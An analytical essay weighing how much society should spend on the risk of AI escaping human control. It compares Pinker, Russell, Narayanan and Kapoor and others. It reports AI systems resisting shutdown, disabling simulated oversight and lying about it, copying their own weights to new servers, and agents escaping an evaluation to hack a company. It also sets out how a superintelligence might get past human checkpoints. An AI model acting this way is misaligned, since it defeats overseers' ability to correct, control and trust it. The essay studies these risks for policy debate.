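# How much to spend on the risk of AI escaping human control, and the case for basic safeguards

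## What the dispute is about

Some people who study artificial intelligence (AI) think that future AI systems could escape human control, that human extinction could follow, and that governments, companies and donors should spend large sums now to prevent it. Others reply that societies have controlled dangerous technologies before with laws, norms and good engineering, and that AI calls for the same ordinary safeguards, such as testing, limited permissions, monitoring and audits. A third group takes the danger seriously but would still put most of the money elsewhere for now. These groups disagree partly about facts, such as what AI systems can do and how soon. They also disagree about how to budget for something that nobody has seen happen, so even people who agree on the facts can differ on how much to spend.

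The worry that AI will escape human control is about as old as the computer. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), warned in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that a machine able to learn would "in no way be obliged to make such decisions as we should have made". The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), counts the book as an early example of tech prophecy, his name for warnings that a technology will bring catastrophe on a heedless society. In 1965 the computer scientist I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than people could design a still cleverer one, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) describes more recent warnings, starting with one Stephen Hawking wrote with two AI researchers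 in 2014. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to pause giant AI experiments. Two months later, a one-sentence statement with hundreds of prominent signatories said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Policymakers had largely moved on by the Paris summit of early 2025, but the argument returned in September 2026. GZERO Media reported that after an employee of the AI company Anthropic publicly resigned over the danger, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and a slower pace of development, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI backed him, and President Trump immediately rejected the idea.

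### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Definitions vary, so people can disagree about whether AGI has arrived. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries, uses a stricter definition, under which AGI must equal or surpass people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. When OpenAI tried to claim in 2026 that it had achieved AGI, the political scientist Ian Bremmer replied in his GZERO Media column that no system was yet better than most humans at most tasks, and that nobody entirely agrees on the criteria.

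A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest", as the philosopher Nick Bostrom puts it, whose 2014 book popularized the term. Some people doubt that the term refers to anything. Pinker, for example, doubts that general intelligence is a coherent concept, because he sees intelligence as a collection of particular skills rather than a quantity that a machine could keep gaining.

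Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight Institute essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes misalignment from misuse, in which a person intends harm. In their account, a misaligned system works as its designers built it and nobody intends harm, but the design or the command failed to capture what people wanted.

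Loss of control means AI systems acting against their operators' wishes in ways that people can no longer correct or stop. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), neither AI research nor other safety-critical industries have a common definition, although California already lists loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of frontier models should report. The European Union's Code of Practice, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists alongside other definitions, describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Bengio and colleagues use a much stricter definition, in which the systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) uses a looser one, under which even a chatbot that gets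 round one of its guardrails is technically a loss-of-control event. People may therefore agree about every incident on record and still disagree about whether loss of control happens every week or has never happened.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and unrecoverable collapse or disempowerment of humanity. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm that humanity would survive. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found both critics and believers using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms, and proposed keeping "existential" for extinction alone. The broader definition given here, which they trace to the philosopher Toby Ord, fits loss of control better, because people could permanently lose their say over the future without dying out. The taxonomy in *AI Loss of Control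 Incident Management* (2026) is accordingly based on whether control is extremely costly or impossible to regain.

The distinction matters for budgets, as two imagined cases show. In the first, which Narayanan and Kapoor mention, a single AI agent controls almost every consumer device, misbehaves, and destroys data on an enormous scale. Businesses would fail and some people might die. The rest would restore what they could from backups, sue the company, and write new rules. A sensible budget for that risk can reserve a good share for response and recovery, and it can grow after a smaller accident has revealed the weak points. In the second case, a superintelligent system with the wrong goal takes permanent control of the infrastructure people depend on. Money set aside for recovery would be useless, and there would be no earlier case to learn from, so any spending that helps has to happen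 beforehand.

A small chance of extinction can also mean more expected deaths than a much larger chance of a lesser accident. A one-in-100 chance of an accident that kills 100,000 people comes to 1,000 expected deaths. A chance of extinction a thousand times smaller, one in 100,000, comes to about 80,000 expected deaths in a world of eight billion, not counting people who would have been born later. Much of the dispute is about whether anyone can tell a chance of one in 100,000 from no chance at all.

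### How control might be lost

Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, lay out the usual argument step by step. It begins with the difficulty of saying what one wants. King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and then could not eat. Developers rewarded an agent for points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to win the race, but it went round in circles collecting points and never finished. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot. The next step is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals call for the same means. A system achieves nothing once it stops running, and it achieves more with more money, computers and information.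 A capable planner with almost any goal therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown, gather resources and keep people from changing its goal, even if it has no hatred of people. Sooner or later the operators notice that the system is doing something they did not intend and try to correct it or switch it off. This would obstruct its goal, so it has a reason to resist them. The operators would succeed against a weak system, but a superintelligent one, perhaps produced by the self-improvement that Good imagined, could foresee and counter their moves, and people might never get control back.

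Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for AI to escape human control. The system must have the capabilities to undermine control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity, for instance with access to cloud computing or permission to move money. The contributors include both Kapoor, who doubts the risk, and Stuart Russell, who is prominent among those worried about it. Doubters tend to dispute one of the three conditions. Pinker denies the propensity because, he argues, being smart is not the same as wanting something. Narayanan and Kapoor focus more on deployment, arguing that organisations do not usually hand consequential decisions to a system until it has proved itself on smaller ones. Brookings said in July 2025 that the capabilities were a long way off.

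Some laboratory evidence bears on the first two conditions. In their review, Bengio and colleagues report that models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about having done so. In at least one study, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that models mostly failed at such actions in basic ways or were caught, and that no system could yet string them together over long periods in the real world. They also judged that the relevant abilities were improving, though nobody could give a timeline. These experiments show that the behaviour is possible under some instructions, but not how often it would arise unprompted, which is what someone setting a budget most needs to know.

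### What there is to spend

"Resources" here covers public money, philanthropic money, and companies' staff and computing power, which are hard to exchange for one another. Public money pays for government institutes, grants and officials who understand the technology well enough to inspect it. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, has awarded seed grants of up to £200,000 for safeguarding societal systems. Donors can act faster than governments and fund unpopular ideas, but they can also lose interest. Companies have staff who know the newest models from the inside and the computing power to run experiments on them, neither of which governments or donors can easily buy. Engineers and chips assigned to safety tests are unavailable for work on the next product, and Bengio and colleagues expect competition to push companies towards weaker safeguards where safeguards take money or time.

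Legislators' attention is also limited. American state legislators introduced about 700 AI-related bills in 2024, by Narayanan and Kapoor's count, and a committee that spends its session on extinction risk has less time for surveillance or biased hiring software. The last resource is economic growth. When a law delays a model or forbids its release, people lose whatever the model would have done for them, though the loss doesn't appear in any government's accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody can reliably estimate it.

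A person can favour a lot of public spending on AI's risks and little restriction, as these two do. They want more public funding for research on the risks, and they want governments to invest in resilience, a society's capacity to withstand, adapt to and recover from harm, whatever its source. They reject nonproliferation, the attempt to prevent harm by restricting who may build, release or use powerful models. Part of their reason is that a grant for better defences takes only money, whereas a compulsory licence for building a model takes away freedom, which in their view a liberal state should not do on the strength of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they also observe that a president acting alone can impose restrictions on companies, while resilience takes legislation, appropriations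 and agencies that work together. It would be just as coherent to see little use in grants and want a strict licensing law, which would cost the treasury little but possibly cost the economy a lot.

### Three questions and four positions

The dispute is about whether the risk is real, how much society should spend on it, and what that spending should buy. Much of the public argument treats the first two questions as one, as if showing that the risk is real settled how much to spend. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) separated the questions in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, their reply to the extinction statement. They accepted that recent advances had perhaps raised the probability that some future system would go rogue and wipe out humanity, but they denied that preventing this was a global priority, because other AI risks were as important and much more urgent.

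Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could help show whether it is. That is a reason to fund the research. Someone who doubts the danger may therefore support a larger research budget than someone who believes in it but thinks it is far off.

The choice of what to fund matters as well as the amount, because some measures undo others, and two governments with equal budgets could work against each other. Keeping powerful models in a few hands might help to contain a superintelligence, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede, but it concentrates power and exposes everyone who depends on those models to the same flaws. Open release distributes power and defensive tools more widely, but would make a dangerous system harder to contain.

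Brookings favours funding only investigation for now. It considers the alignment problem real and unsolved and wants work on misalignment in present systems to continue, but thinks policymakers and researchers should give most of their time and energy to more urgent harms. (Meta is among the institution's donors; Brookings states that donors do not influence its findings.) Its advice depends on a July 2025 judgement that general intelligence was remote. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the length of tasks agents could complete alone was doubling every seven months on average, so the advice may not hold for long.

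People who favor heavy spending give different reasons for it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a forecasting group's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, opposes setting aside "speculative" risks until they become immediate, and disputes that controlling AI systems will be enough without aligning them. *Radical Optionality* (2026) argues for early investment without claiming that catastrophe is likely. Its premises are that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution may appear within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, that governments will have to oversee it to some degree, and that competent institutions take years to build.

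| Position | Is the risk real? | How much to spend? | What to buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinker | No; the threats are "chimerical" | Nothing beyond ordinary safety work | Testing, gradual design, sound laws and norms |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Unknown; it may be zero | More than now, on research and resilience | Risk research, incident reporting, defences outside the model; no nonproliferation |
| Investigate only, for now (Brookings) | Yes, but distant | Little until the systems are closer | Research on misalignment in present systems |
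| Spend heavily now (AI Futures Project; *Radical Optionality*) | Yes, or too plausible to wait for proof | Much, and early | Alignment research; government capacity |

Pinker doesn't name a sum, so his entry under spending is what his argument implies. Everyone in the other three rows would pay for some research, but they disagree about how long other measures can wait and whether a government should restrict AI companies before any harm has occurred.

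## Pinker's case that norms and institutions tame technology

Pinker would spend very little on the risk of AI escaping human control, partly because he thinks people who predict catastrophe from a technology forget the laws, customs and engineering habits that others will use to control it. His 2019 essay sets out this general view, applies it to government surveillance, and then turns to AI.

### Ideas as causes

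By prophecy Pinker means warning a decadent people that catastrophe is coming as punishment, as the Old Testament prophets did, rather than forecasting. He traces the modern kind to the Romantics' revolt against the factories of the Industrial Revolution, and perhaps further back to the stories of Prometheus, Pandora and Faust.

Pinker takes his account of society from Wiener, whose book he also counts among the prophecies. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a setting and acts on the difference. Wiener thought a community could regulate itself in a similar way through its laws, customs, press and institutions. People notice a harm and complain, and in a healthy society officials respond by changing how they govern. Pinker concludes that ideas, which are patterns of information in people's brains, change what people do and so shape history as surely as climate or geography. He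 calls the opposing view, that a society's machines settle its fate, technological determinism, and he thinks events keep refuting it, citing the years 1984 and 2001 as examples.

But warnings are ideas too. Someone who publicises a danger and gets a rule changed is doing what Wiener thought a healthy society needed, so Pinker can't object to warnings as such. He objects to false warnings because they also have effects. He says panic about suitcase nuclear bombs and home-made bioweapons pushed governments into collecting phone records in bulk, which did little for security. But his theory of society can't by itself show that the warnings about AI are false.

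### Surveillance and accidents

In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum told a class of graduate students, Pinker among them, not to work on speech recognition, because its only conceivable use was government surveillance. Pinker argues that freedom of thought depends almost entirely on norms and institutions, and hardly at all on technology. Inquisitors and revolutionaries killed people for their opinions when everyone still wrote with quills. Britain jailed the philosopher Bertrand Russell for his pacifism during the First World War, when radio was new. In the 1950s, when a computer filled a room, hundreds of American writers and scholars suffered professionally for their liberal views. Today, with far better machines, comedians mock the president every night. The pattern also holds across countries, as the most technologically advanced score highest for democracy and human rights,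 while many technologically backward strongman states jail or kill their critics. In any century, the network that dissidents use to reach an audience also exposes them. Rich democracies have long been able to put a camera in every bar and bedroom, but they haven't. Pinker therefore thinks campaigners should worry less about surveillance programmes and more about vague criminal statutes that let prosecutors go after anyone.

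These comparisons are good evidence that advanced technology doesn't make a society unfree. They are much weaker evidence about what it adds when a government is already repressive, because the most technologically advanced countries in Pinker's comparison are mostly not the most repressive ones. He mentions the combination of advanced technology and repressive government but sets it aside as hypothetical. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, who share much of his scepticism about extinction, take it more seriously. Their 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema*, *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk*, lists the misuse of AI by authoritarian governments among harms that researchers have already documented.

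The example is also an imperfect guide to loss of control. A wiretap does nothing until an official orders it, so a norm that restrains officials also restrains the wiretap. On Pinker's account, norms work by regulating the behaviour of the humans who share them, so they would restrain an AI system only through the people who build and run it. That is enough as long as those people can correct the system or switch it off, but the two sides disagree about whether people could ever lose that ability.

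Pinker's other historical evidence is the safety record. At the start of the twentieth century, Western societies put up with shocking rates of death and mutilation in factories, homes and transport. Over the following decades people came to value human life more highly, and governments and engineers used accident statistics to write regulations, invent protective devices and change designs. Pinker reports that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent, and often by 99 percent, since their highs in the first half of the century. He counts even some silly rules, such as the ban on using a mobile phone near a petrol pump, as signs of a society obsessed with safety. He complains that prophets of AI doom write as if none of this had happened and engineers might suddenly hand the physical world to untested machines.

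This impressive record supports spending on the reporting, inspection and redesign that produced it, but it doesn't show that safety was cheap. The improvement also depended on statistics from a great many accidents, each small enough to leave people who could learn from it. Pinker's history is encouraging about AI failures of that kind. But a failure that nobody could reverse would leave no series of accidents to learn from, so the 95 percent fall is little evidence either way about that risk.

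### Does intelligence come with a desire for power?

The essay's best-known argument about AI separates intelligence from motivation. Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. Human goals came from natural selection, which is competitive, so human reasoning comes with a desire to dominate rivals and hoard resources. An engineered system did not evolve that way. Pinker thinks people who expect it to subjugate humanity because humans subjugated other animals are mistaking a trait of one primate species for the nature of intelligence.

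People who warn about AI mostly agree with this. Their orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Pinker remarks that this is just a fancy name for David Hume's distinction between reason and the passions. But the separation doesn't reassure people who worry about AI, because it also means that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. They add instrumental convergence, the claim described earlier that most goals give a capable planner a reason to stay running and gather resources, even if it has no wish to dominate.

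Pinker called this argument fallacious in a conversation with Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, published by the Future of Life Institute as *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). He said that his iPhone takes no steps to stop him dropping it in a toilet or letting its battery run down, and that nobody would buy it if it whined and disobeyed as its power fell. He also pointed out that a bee dies when it stings an intruder, because evolution has programmed it to protect the colony rather than itself. He concluded that it isn't true by definition that an intelligent system must maximise its own power or survival.

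That much seems right, but Pinker refutes a stronger claim than his opponents need. Russell said he knew of no serious thinker who rested the case on a will to dominance, and he called that version a straw man. His own claim concerned systems that choose actions by ranking their consequences. He cited the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that a powerful enough system of this type, given any finite list of goals, will try to get more computing power and other resources. An iPhone doesn't plan, so this argument doesn't apply to it. The bee dies because its death serves the colony, and instrumental convergence allows for that, since on that view survival is worth having only while it helps with the goal. The examples do show that useful machines without a drive to survive are possible and that customers prefer them, but they don't show that companies will keep building only such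 machines.

### How far intelligence goes

Pinker is doubtful about general intelligence because he sees the mind as "a contraption of gadgets", each with its own job. People are equipped to find food, win friends and bring up children, and computers to simulate the climate or sort accounts. Each ability depends on knowledge, and knowledge comes from observation and experiment, which can go no faster than the physical world allows, however fast the processor. Pinker thinks the alarming scenarios treat a real machine as if it were Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and motion of every particle and calculates the future from them.

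Russell granted in the Future of Life Institute conversation that there is no single scale of intelligence. Chimpanzees beat people at short-term memory for digits, yet he said they don't have much of a chance against humans. He suggested thinking about generality by starting from Go, a board game at which machines had already far surpassed people. Go is easier than the real world because the player sees the whole board, knows all the rules, has a couple of hundred legal moves at a time, and finishes within a couple of hundred turns. In the real world much is hidden, the rules have to be learned, and a person with some 600 muscles makes plans that run for years. AI researchers relax these restrictions one at a time. If they relaxed them all while keeping the quality of play, a general or a chief executive facing such a system might find every plan anticipated. Russell called this conceivable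 but said he wasn't necessarily calling it plausible.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander has since replied more bluntly in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He writes that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass human beings. He says his argument requires nothing more philosophically dubious than that.

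Alexander is right that people can rank minds without a theory of intelligence. But we can't tell from the ranking how much control over the world each further step would bring, and Pinker's point about experiments still applies there. He also used it against Russell, arguing that if the world is too chaotic for engineers to foresee everything an AI might do, it is also too chaotic for the AI to foresee everything people might do. This is a reason to doubt that an AI could be omniscient, but less of a reason to feel safe, because the AI would only have to out-plan the people trying to stop it, who face the same chaos.

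### Brilliant engineers who forget the brakes

In other stories, an AI causes harm without malice, as when engineers tell a system to hold the water behind a dam at a certain level and it floods a town. Pinker calls such scenarios self-refuting. They assume engineers gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of everything without testing it, and a machine clever enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what its instructions meant. For Pinker, intelligence includes balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker intends, so a system that lacked these abilities wouldn't be superintelligent. In the 2020 conversation, he pointed out that even a car is designed to do more than get from A to B as fast as possible. It also has brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter.

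The part of this argument about the stupid machine is in tension with Pinker's own separation of intelligence from goals. Understanding what somebody wants takes intelligence, but it doesn't supply the motivation to want the same thing. A system could know what its designers had in mind and still pursue the goal they actually built into it. Russell complained along similar lines in the Future of Life Institute conversation that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean that a system always behaves as we wish, which defines the problem away without solving it.

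Russell answered the point about brakes by saying that counting goals is a red herring. A system with a thousand goals still has to trade them off, so it ends up with one ranking of possible futures. Its designers need that ranking to match what people care about, but they will leave things out. No list of human values mentions the colour of the sky, because nobody can change it, but people would be very upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. Suppose a system divides 100 units of some resource between two uses, *x* and *y*, and its instructions are to make *x* as large as possible. It will choose *x* = 100 and *y* = 0, however much people value *y*. Adding *y* to the instructions fixes that case but not the next omission. Russell said that under fairly general algebraic conditions an optimiser will push the variables its designers left out to extreme values.

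Pinker's natural answer is testing, but Russell doubted that testing would be enough. He said that Intel had tested the arithmetic of its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed a bug, and that testing a system that acts in the world would mean simulating the world. He also gave an example of clever people choosing the wrong objective. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, had told him that only someone extremely stupid would give a powerful system the wrong objective and deploy it globally. When Russell asked about optimising for clicks, LeCun said that Facebook had given that up years ago because it was the incorrect objective.

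The Facebook anecdote does not prove that AI will cause extinction, but it does show more of a problem than Pinker allows. Facebook deployed the wrong objective on a global scale, then noticed and changed it, which is the sort of correction Pinker expects of institutions. But the change came after the harm, and the system had no means of resisting it.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct an argument related to Pinker's, the Argument from Human Frailty, which bears directly on budgets. Its premises are that AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human failings such as carelessness, greed or overconfidence, and that people have reason to reduce those failings anyway. Its conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on takeover scenarios in particular. Swoboda and colleagues reply that someone may have to study those scenarios to learn which failings matter most. They also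 suspect that the first premise is either false or uninformative. Separate groups of researchers could each behave responsibly and still produce something dangerous between them. That would make the premise false unless such a case counts as human failing, in which case so does every past technological accident, and the premise gives no guidance.

### Imagining machines without safeguards

In a January 2019 letter on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog, Why Evolution Is True, Pinker accused Russell of a "two-step" common among people who sow fear of AI, in which they imagine an outlandish technology with no obvious safeguards and then announce that it must have safeguards. "Well, yes; that's the point," he wrote. He argued that nobody builds complex machines to do one thing regardless of the consequences, and that even his Cuisinart has a safety guard.

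In the Future of Life Institute conversation, Russell replied that the culture of safety Pinker admires consists of imagining what could go wrong. In his example, a nuclear engineer looks at a design, asks what would happen if the molten sodium met the water on the turbine side, sees that the explosion could rip off the containment, and changes the design. Russell compared the alternative to the party committee at Chernobyl, which kept insisting that nothing bad was happening.

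Pinker conceded that perhaps he had overestimated the AI community's common sense and they did need warning. But he held that drugging everyone to maximise happiness is no ordinary failure mode, and that having so many clever people study it was a misuse of society's "worry budget", which was needed more for climate change. He told Russell that they agreed about most things, and they did nearly agree on the odds. Russell said he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because there would probably be early warnings, and people would then either make the technology safe or restrict it severely.

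Pinker and Russell disagree about where safety comes from. Pinker likes to quote Russell's remark that nobody talks about building bridges that don't fall down, because that is just building bridges. Pinker takes this to mean that competent engineers will make AI safe as part of building it. Russell thinks AI does not yet have an equivalent of the theory that keeps bridges up, and that researchers "literally do not have a clue" how to write down what people want. He proposes building systems that are uncertain about human preferences and behave accordingly, but he listed unsolved problems with that too, such as how to stop a system from changing people's preferences to suit itself. If Russell is right, safety requires research that somebody has to fund even if the danger is unlikely.

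Russell and Pinker also drew opposite lessons from nuclear power. Russell said that the industry had neglected the risks and then, after Chernobyl, shrunk by a factor of ten or more, so people lost the benefits too. Pinker said that exaggerated fear had done the damage, and that burning fossil fuels kills more people every day than Chernobyl did. On either account, societies badly misjudged the danger of a major technology for decades, as they did with fossil fuels. Russell used the fossil fuel industry as an example of a powerful optimiser with a bad objective. Pinker preferred a simpler explanation, that people like energy and no one has had to pay for the external damage. His explanation may well be better, but a century of unpaid damage is also a failure of the institutions he relies on.

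### Don't build one

Pinker's answer to the prospect of a malevolent, all-powerful, always-on and tamperproof computer is "Don't build one." He adds that without human help, an AI with a will to power would be a brain in a vat, since it would need factories for its processors, power stations and robotic limbs.

Richards and colleagues, a group of four that includes a vice president at Google Research, turn this into a list of points at which people could step in. They argue that AI systems depend on people for energy, chips and networks, so a superintelligence that understood this would have an interest in preserving humanity, much as people have an interest in preserving the plants that make their oxygen. It could do without people only if mining, shipping, chipmaking and construction all ran automatically, and robotics is advancing more slowly than software. It could kill on a huge scale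 only with weapons that governments had put under its control. They also reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones, noting that the spread of plants is thought to have helped cause a mass extinction of animals in the Late Devonian. If an AI tried to manipulate people into helping it, they would respond with the kind of training and software now used against phishing. They would give the danger a higher priority if AI passed one of these checkpoints, and until then would fund some research, for instance on detecting manipulative behaviour.

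Swoboda and colleagues put the argument into premises, roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after the world had passed several distinct checkpoints.
2. These include the decision to build it, giving up control of the resources it runs on, a fully automated economy, its access to weapons of mass destruction, and the loss of the ability to shut it down.
3. At any checkpoint, people have the opportunity to intervene.

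The conclusion is that people can prevent the catastrophe by deciding appropriately along the way. Swoboda and colleagues place one checkpoint, the decision to build a superintelligence, before it exists and the rest afterwards. They have little faith in the later ones. By definition a superintelligence far surpasses people at planning and persuasion, so it could earn money on financial markets, hack into military networks, copy itself to many places, and become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would wreck them. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice such a machine and turn it off, but Swoboda and colleagues answer that it would have prepared for that.

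The risk depends heavily on whether the five misses are independent. If, to use an invented number, people would miss each checkpoint one time in ten, five independent misses would happen together once in 100,000 times, and a modest budget might be reasonable. But if a machine that got past the first checkpoint could always get past the other four, all five misses would happen together one time in ten.

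Swoboda and colleagues probably give too little weight to the later checkpoints. Their reply follows from a definition of superintelligence that Pinker rejects. An economy could also remain dependent on manual labor by people for decades after machines had overtaken them at planning. Systems somewhat better than today's might misbehave without being able to outwit everybody, which could give people several usable warnings. Still, an opportunity to intervene only helps if people take it, and premise 3 doesn't establish that they will.

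The authors have more hope for the first checkpoint, provided people recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and cooperate in not building it. They consider both conditions doubtful. New abilities have appeared in models without anyone predicting them, tools for looking inside models can give plausible but misleading explanations, and no leading laboratory joined the pause that the 2023 open letter asked for. Cooperation looked a little less hopeless after the heads of three AI companies backed a slower pace in September 2026.

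"Don't build one" is now a demand of the people Pinker argues with. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* responds to a call for an international treaty banning the technology. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, has urged the industry to stop assuming that superintelligence is inevitable, and a member of Congress wants to ban it. Pinker meant that the decision would be easy. But if it requires a treaty and inspectors to enforce it, not building one could be among the more expensive options. The *Persuasion* essay argues that standards and procedures worked for earlier technologies, from railways to recombinant DNA, but even it calls for independent experts to test and approve the more powerful systems.

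### What has changed since 2019

Pinker's further reason for doubt, in 2019, was that AI wasn't much good. Each current system, he wrote, was an "idiot savant" that could only map well-defined inputs to well-defined outputs, and only when the training set was huge, success could be measured immediately and precisely, the environment didn't change, and the task needed no stepwise or abstract reasoning. A year later he told Russell that deep learning had in some ways already hit a wall, citing a search for music players without a camera that returned ones with cameras. Russell, who was far more worried, also expected deep learning to hit a wall unless researchers brought back older ideas from AI.

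That description is out of date. Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of tasks agents can complete alone was doubling every seven months, which is more than a tripling each year, and completing a long task alone requires reasoning in steps. Pinker also wrote that no program had "made a move toward taking over the lab". Models have since disabled simulated oversight in the laboratory experiments described earlier, though under pressing instructions. Common Dreams reports that a mathematician at Anthropic believes he has found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with the help of the company's Claude model. Nobody had verified the proof, so it can't count as a measurement. Pinker's limit on knowledge also hardly applies to mathematics, since a proof needs no experiments.

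His other arguments don't depend on how good AI was in 2019. Intelligence is still distinct from motivation, and the accident figures still hold. A machine still has to learn about the physical world by acting in it, and still needs hardware that people supply. But how weak AI was did affect how soon any of this would matter, and so how long a government could reasonably wait before spending.

Pinker has partly changed his mind about AI risk. In *Steven Pinker*, an interview for *The Times*, Marriott (2025) found him doubtful about the wilder predictions for office work, because a tendency to make things up was "built into the architecture" of language models. In September 2026 Alexander challenged him to a public debate about extinction. Pinker declined, calling such debates a spectator sport, and replied with an open letter in the magazine *Quillette*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed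 an account of the letter from the news site The Decoder in *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*. Pinker still thinks that the paperclip story, in which a machine sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips, rests on confusing intelligence with a desire to dominate. But he admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not foresee how recklessly AI companies would release their products. He now names bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents as real risks, and wants careful safety engineering backed by independent oversight, accountability and human control.

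The admission about recklessness weakens the 2019 essay more than the other one does. Pinker could be wrong about the machines and still be right that sensible people would test them before handing over control. But he had assumed that advanced societies already had this good sense, and had called scenarios without it self-refuting. If companies release powerful systems recklessly, it is no longer absurd to imagine a foolish designer, and someone outside the companies needs the money and authority to enforce the safeguards he recommends.

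## The case for treating AI as normal technology and building resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor share much of Pinker's outlook. They think people and institutions decide what a technology does to a society, and that superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is an incoherent idea. But unlike Pinker, who mostly relies on engineers and institutions to keep doing what they have done, they think governments have neglected ordinary protective work for years and should spend much more on it.

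In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. They use the word to describe AI today, to predict its foreseeable future, and to recommend treating it as a tool that people can and should keep control of. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) clarify that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. In a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that threats to humanity were a valid worry and that he was glad people were researching them. But he expects AI to transform the world over decades rather than months or years.

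### Why the effects might come slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four steps that people often conflate. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of that use through society, which may require firms to reorganise and legislators to change the law. Invention can move much faster than the other three. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners saw big gains only after they redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired and trained people. AI may be following the same course. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so little that it accounted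 for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours.

Organisations adopt AI even more slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had used information that wouldn't yet exist when a doctor needed the prediction. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious, and caution limits how fast developers can learn. A program can play itself at chess millions of times in a few hours, but developers of self-driving cars have needed more than two decades of careful trials on real roads.

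If all this holds for AI in general, a government can watch problems develop and pay for remedies as it goes. But attackers don't have to wait for businesses to reorganise around AI before using it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in their May 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say that only their argument about jobs and the economy depends on slow diffusion, while their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability (the offence-defence balance).

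AI companies don't have to wait for adoption either, because they run their newest models long before any customer adopts them. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kapoor and Narayanan later admitted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation. So although slow diffusion is a good reason to be patient about unemployment, it is a much weaker reason to be patient about loss of control.

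Some also question whether electricity is the right comparison. The AI Futures Project denies that advanced AI would diffuse slowly or that its progress has strict speed limits. The journalist Derek Thompson mostly accepts the economic argument and calls the 2025 essay one of the wisest things he has read about AI. But in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he asks what would follow if the essay were wrong. He writes that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses", and he asks in particular what would happen if AI systems began to build better AI systems.

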